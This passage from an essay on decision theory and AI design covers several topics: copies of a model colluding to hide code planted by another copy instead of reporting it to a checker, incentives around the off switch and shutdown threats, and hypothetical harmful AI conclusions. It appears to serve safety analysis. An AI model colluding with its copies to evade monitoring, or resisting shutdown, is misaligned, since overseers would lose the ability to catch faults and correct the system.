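This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the developer hopes both players will defect. If the copies follow CDT, each reports, because reporting is worth 1 more whatever the other does. If they follow FDT, each stays silent, because each gets 0 if both stay silent and −2 if both report. They would stay silent as long as they expected to make the same choice more than two-thirds of the time. Anthropic's researchers once tested early language models on Newcomb's problem partly because they worried that a model that follows EDT might not point out flaws in a plan that another instance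 had written.

A developer might therefore prefer a model that follows CDT, at least for checking other models' work. The Kimi experiment suggests that a short course of training could move a model toward CDT. But the model would also defect when everyone would benefit from cooperation, such as when sharing a limited resource, and it would be easier for outsiders to exploit.

The protection also works only if each copy cares about its own score. If both copies want the same outcome in the world, such as getting the hidden code to customers, even a copy that follows CDT will stay silent, because reporting the code would get it removed. Misaligned AIs that care about outcomes in the world are the more dangerous kind. CDT agents can also cooperate when they meet repeatedly and can punish one another, and fairly simple fuel-pricing programs already seem to have colluded.

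According to one researcher, safety staff at the leading AI companies mostly discuss decision theory in connection with collusion between instances of a model. The researcher's impression was that such collusion is probably quite feasible, though it is unclear how it would happen. Developers would be unwise to rely on CDT alone to prevent it. It would be safer to have a different model do the checking, or to reward the checker for catching faults that humans have planted.

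### Bargaining and threats between AI systems

AI systems that belong to different companies or countries may have to bargain with one another, and a bad decision theory could lead to large losses. Suppose two systems have to divide $10 and each can bind itself to a demand. Each has a reason to commit first, because the other will then have to take what is left. AI researchers call this a commitment race, and if both systems rush to demand $9, neither gets anything.

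The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, cites such cases in its research agenda as a reason to work on decision theory. One concern is that agents have to make commitments based on a picture of the world that may be wrong. A commitment can protect an agent from exploitation, but the agent might reasonably hesitate to make one if it suspects that its picture leaves out something important. According to the agenda, existing theories don't deal well with this problem. They usually assume that an agent has already thought of every possibility.

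The paper mostly sets CDT aside. It illustrates the alternative with a game by the writer Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 people each choose C or D without communicating. Choosing C gives each of the other players $2, and choosing D gives you $5. If everyone chooses C, each gets 19 × $2 = $38. If everyone chooses D, each gets $5. CDT recommends D, which is worth $5 more whatever the others do. EDT recommends C if the probability you assign to each other player choosing C is more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points, higher when you choose C than when you choose D.

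The agenda also appeals to the evidentialist wager. If the universe contains a vast number of agents similar to you, your choice is evidence about what all of them do, so far more is at stake if EDT is correct than if CDT is. Someone who is unsure should then act as though EDT were correct. The agenda adds that handling such problems well may matter even more than giving AI systems the right goals. This claim is hard to accept because it depends on distant agents whose choices nobody could ever check, and because the same reasoning would favour any theory, however unlikely, under which the stakes were large enough.

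Following FDT or UDT wouldn't guarantee good bargains either. Reasoners who can predict each other can get stuck in what one researcher calls a mutual blackmail double bind. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose each player suspects that the other will cooperate 1% of the time with someone who does the same, and will otherwise always defect. Doing the same yields about 1.01 points on average, whereas the most a player can get against constant defection is 1. Both players therefore cooperate only 1% of the time, although each could have had 2 points if both had always cooperated.

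Yudkowsky's argument that a logical decision theorist could take nearly everything from the descendants of a CDT agent also has weak points. The researcher Linda Linsefors objected that the opponent would have to know the descendant's history, which the descendant could try to hide. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni discusses how far CDT agents can protect themselves by making commitments. A commenter had suggested that if CDT agents would commit to acting like followers of FDT-style theories, everyone is under pressure to adopt those theories. DiGiovanni replied that a CDT agent has reason to act that way only where its commitment causally influences what others predict.

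In practice, a developer could handle many problems by building an AI that follows CDT and can make credible commitments early. Retro blackmail would still be a problem, because the blackmailer's evidence predates any commitment the AI could make. A developer worried about it could keep the original code secret, or train the system from the start to refuse threats. The developer would be choosing a disposition for the AI, much as someone who accepts CDT as a criterion of rightness might build a machine that takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

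### Absolute prohibitions

All of these designs have the AI pursue the best outcome, however that is defined. Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* that developers should instead forbid certain acts outright, no matter how much good would come of them. An AI that concludes it ought to kill millions of people is far more likely to have been given the wrong goals than to be doing what people want. A prohibition would stop it in either case.

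Barrington thinks prohibitions could also make it easier to turn an AI off. An AI that only maximises value will usually have a preference about whether somebody presses its off switch, and researchers have found it very hard to balance its incentives so that it is indifferent. An AI with a duty not to interfere doesn't need this balance, because it can prefer to keep running and still leave the switch alone.

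Almost everything an AI does has some tiny chance of killing someone, so an AI that refused all such risks couldn't act. Barrington's solution is to calculate the expected seriousness of each act's violation and round it. If the AI rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a 1% chance of killing one person is 0.01 expected deaths, which rounds to 0, so the AI may take the risk if the benefits are worth it. A 1% chance of killing 1,000 people is 10 expected deaths, which no benefit can justify.

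An AI that works like this doesn't maximise expected utility, since it violates independence. In Barrington's example, a man points a revolver with 100 chambers and one bullet at a woman. If the bullet is in the first chamber, firing will kill her and not firing will lead to many other deaths. If it is in any other chamber, firing will only scare her and not firing will do nothing. If he knows where the bullet is, he shouldn't fire, whichever chamber it is in. But if he doesn't know, he should fire, because the 1% risk of killing her is small enough to round to zero.

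Barrington denies that this makes the AI irrational. A money pump leaves an agent with a worse outcome, but someone who believes in absolute duties doesn't judge acts only by their outcomes. Training also wouldn't necessarily remove the prohibitions, though the exploitation argument might suggest it would. Developers could punish the AI for taking a forbidden risk even when it turned out well, or train two parts, one that proposes plans and one that vetoes unacceptable risks. Both replies are reasonable, but Barrington also expects the system to look for loopholes in its duties, and a part that keeps proposing plans has many chances to find one.

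D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, thinks nobody has found an uncontentious way to combine absolute prohibitions with uncertainty. Any threshold for acceptable risk is arbitrary, and a badly designed rule might not distinguish between causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction if the AI had to do one or the other. Barrington's rounding handles that choice because the expected numbers of deaths are so different. It does less well with small risks that add up. If an AI takes 100 separate 1% risks of killing someone, it has about a 63% chance of killing at least one person, even though each risk rounds to zero. Barrington suggests allowing less risk to an agent that has already taken some.

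But if a million copies of the AI are running, each may have taken only one small risk. The question of whether the limit on risk should apply to each copy or to all of them together is similar to the one on which CDT and FDT differ, which is whether an agent should treat its choice as one act or as the output of a function that many systems compute. Prohibitions don't remove the need for decision theory, because an AI still has to work out how likely an act is to break a rule "if" it performs the act, and that requires some interpretation of "if".

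D'Alessandro also warns that an AI with respectable moral principles could be dangerous. Many philosophers think that causing harm is much worse than failing to provide a similar benefit. Creating a person causes both suffering and happiness, so an AI that agreed with them might conclude that having children is wrong unless the happiness is vastly greater. If it expected people to use it to help create trillions of new lives, it might decide to sterilise humanity first. A rule against killing wouldn't prevent this. Barrington's proposal is narrower than a complete moral theory, but its safety still depends on somebody thinking of everything that should be on the list.

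*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) defends a related idea, in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Such preferences violate continuity, though Bales doubts that this would make an agent exploitable. The paper studies an AI that tries to satisfy a human's preferences without being sure what they are. It leaves open how the approach would work with many humans and many AI systems, where decision theories disagree most.

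### Could there be three different best theories?

Philosophers were asking whether one decision theory can serve several purposes before AI made the question urgent. Buchak (2009), a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, explains that people use decision theory to guide their own choices, to judge other people's, and to predict and explain what people do. Bermúdez asks whether one theory can do all of this.

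In *The End of Decision Theory*, Weatherson thinks the purpose of decision theory is to describe how an idealised decider chooses, because this helps to explain real behaviour. We shouldn't copy the idealised decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it is so unlike us. For example, an ideal reasoner whose thinking takes no time or effort has no reason to ask whether more thinking is worthwhile, so a real machine that copied it might never act.

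Even a theory that is right about rationality could be a poor guide to predicting or designing AI. Suppose CDT is the true account of rational choice, and a company trains a model on human writing and rewards its copies for working as a team. The model says it would take one box in Newcomb's problem, and it cooperates with its copies whether or not CDT recommends it. The best way to predict its behaviour is to study its training, though EDT may be the closest of the standard theories. The company's best design follows neither CDT nor FDT, because the company wants the model to refuse retro blackmail and to report its copies' mistakes. CDT recommends reporting the copies but paying the blackmailer. FDT recommends refusing the blackmailer but, at least if the model's goal is a high score for itself, covering for the copies.

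A theory of rationality evaluates an agent's choices by the agent's goals, while developers evaluate a design by their own goals. If developers were certain that the AI had the right goals, they would mostly want it to pursue them as effectively as possible. If it might have the wrong goals, they have reason to want an agent that is worse at achieving them. For example, an AI that never gives in to threats might also ignore a developer who threatens to shut it down.

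The three theories can't be completely independent, though. If developers successfully build in a theory, it becomes the best guide to what the system will do, at least until the system rewrites itself. If AI systems become good at philosophy and act on their conclusions, knowing the true theory would help predict them. Developers are agents too, so when two companies with similar engineers decide what to build, each engineer needs some view about whether to treat the other's choice as fixed.

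Another reason to expect the theories to differ is that they have to cope with different ranges of problems. Barnett points out that someone choosing what to program into an AI can dismiss a puzzle because the AI will never face it, but someone looking for the ideal theory of rationality can't. Neal thinks we should test even a theory of rationality on realistic problems, with no fantastic elements, and against the intuitions that survive careful thought about them. This seems right, at least for design.

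Sjölander asks how well a population would do if everyone had to follow the same theory. This is closer to the developer's position, because a company that gives one model to millions of users is doing something very similar. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, a new theory called personal decision theory is optimal by this measure. But each agent in the analysis makes a single yes-or-no choice and acts independently of the others, and copies of a model often do neither.

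A company could accept Neal's argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, predict that its own model would take only one, and still have no reason to change the model, because the model will never face that choice.
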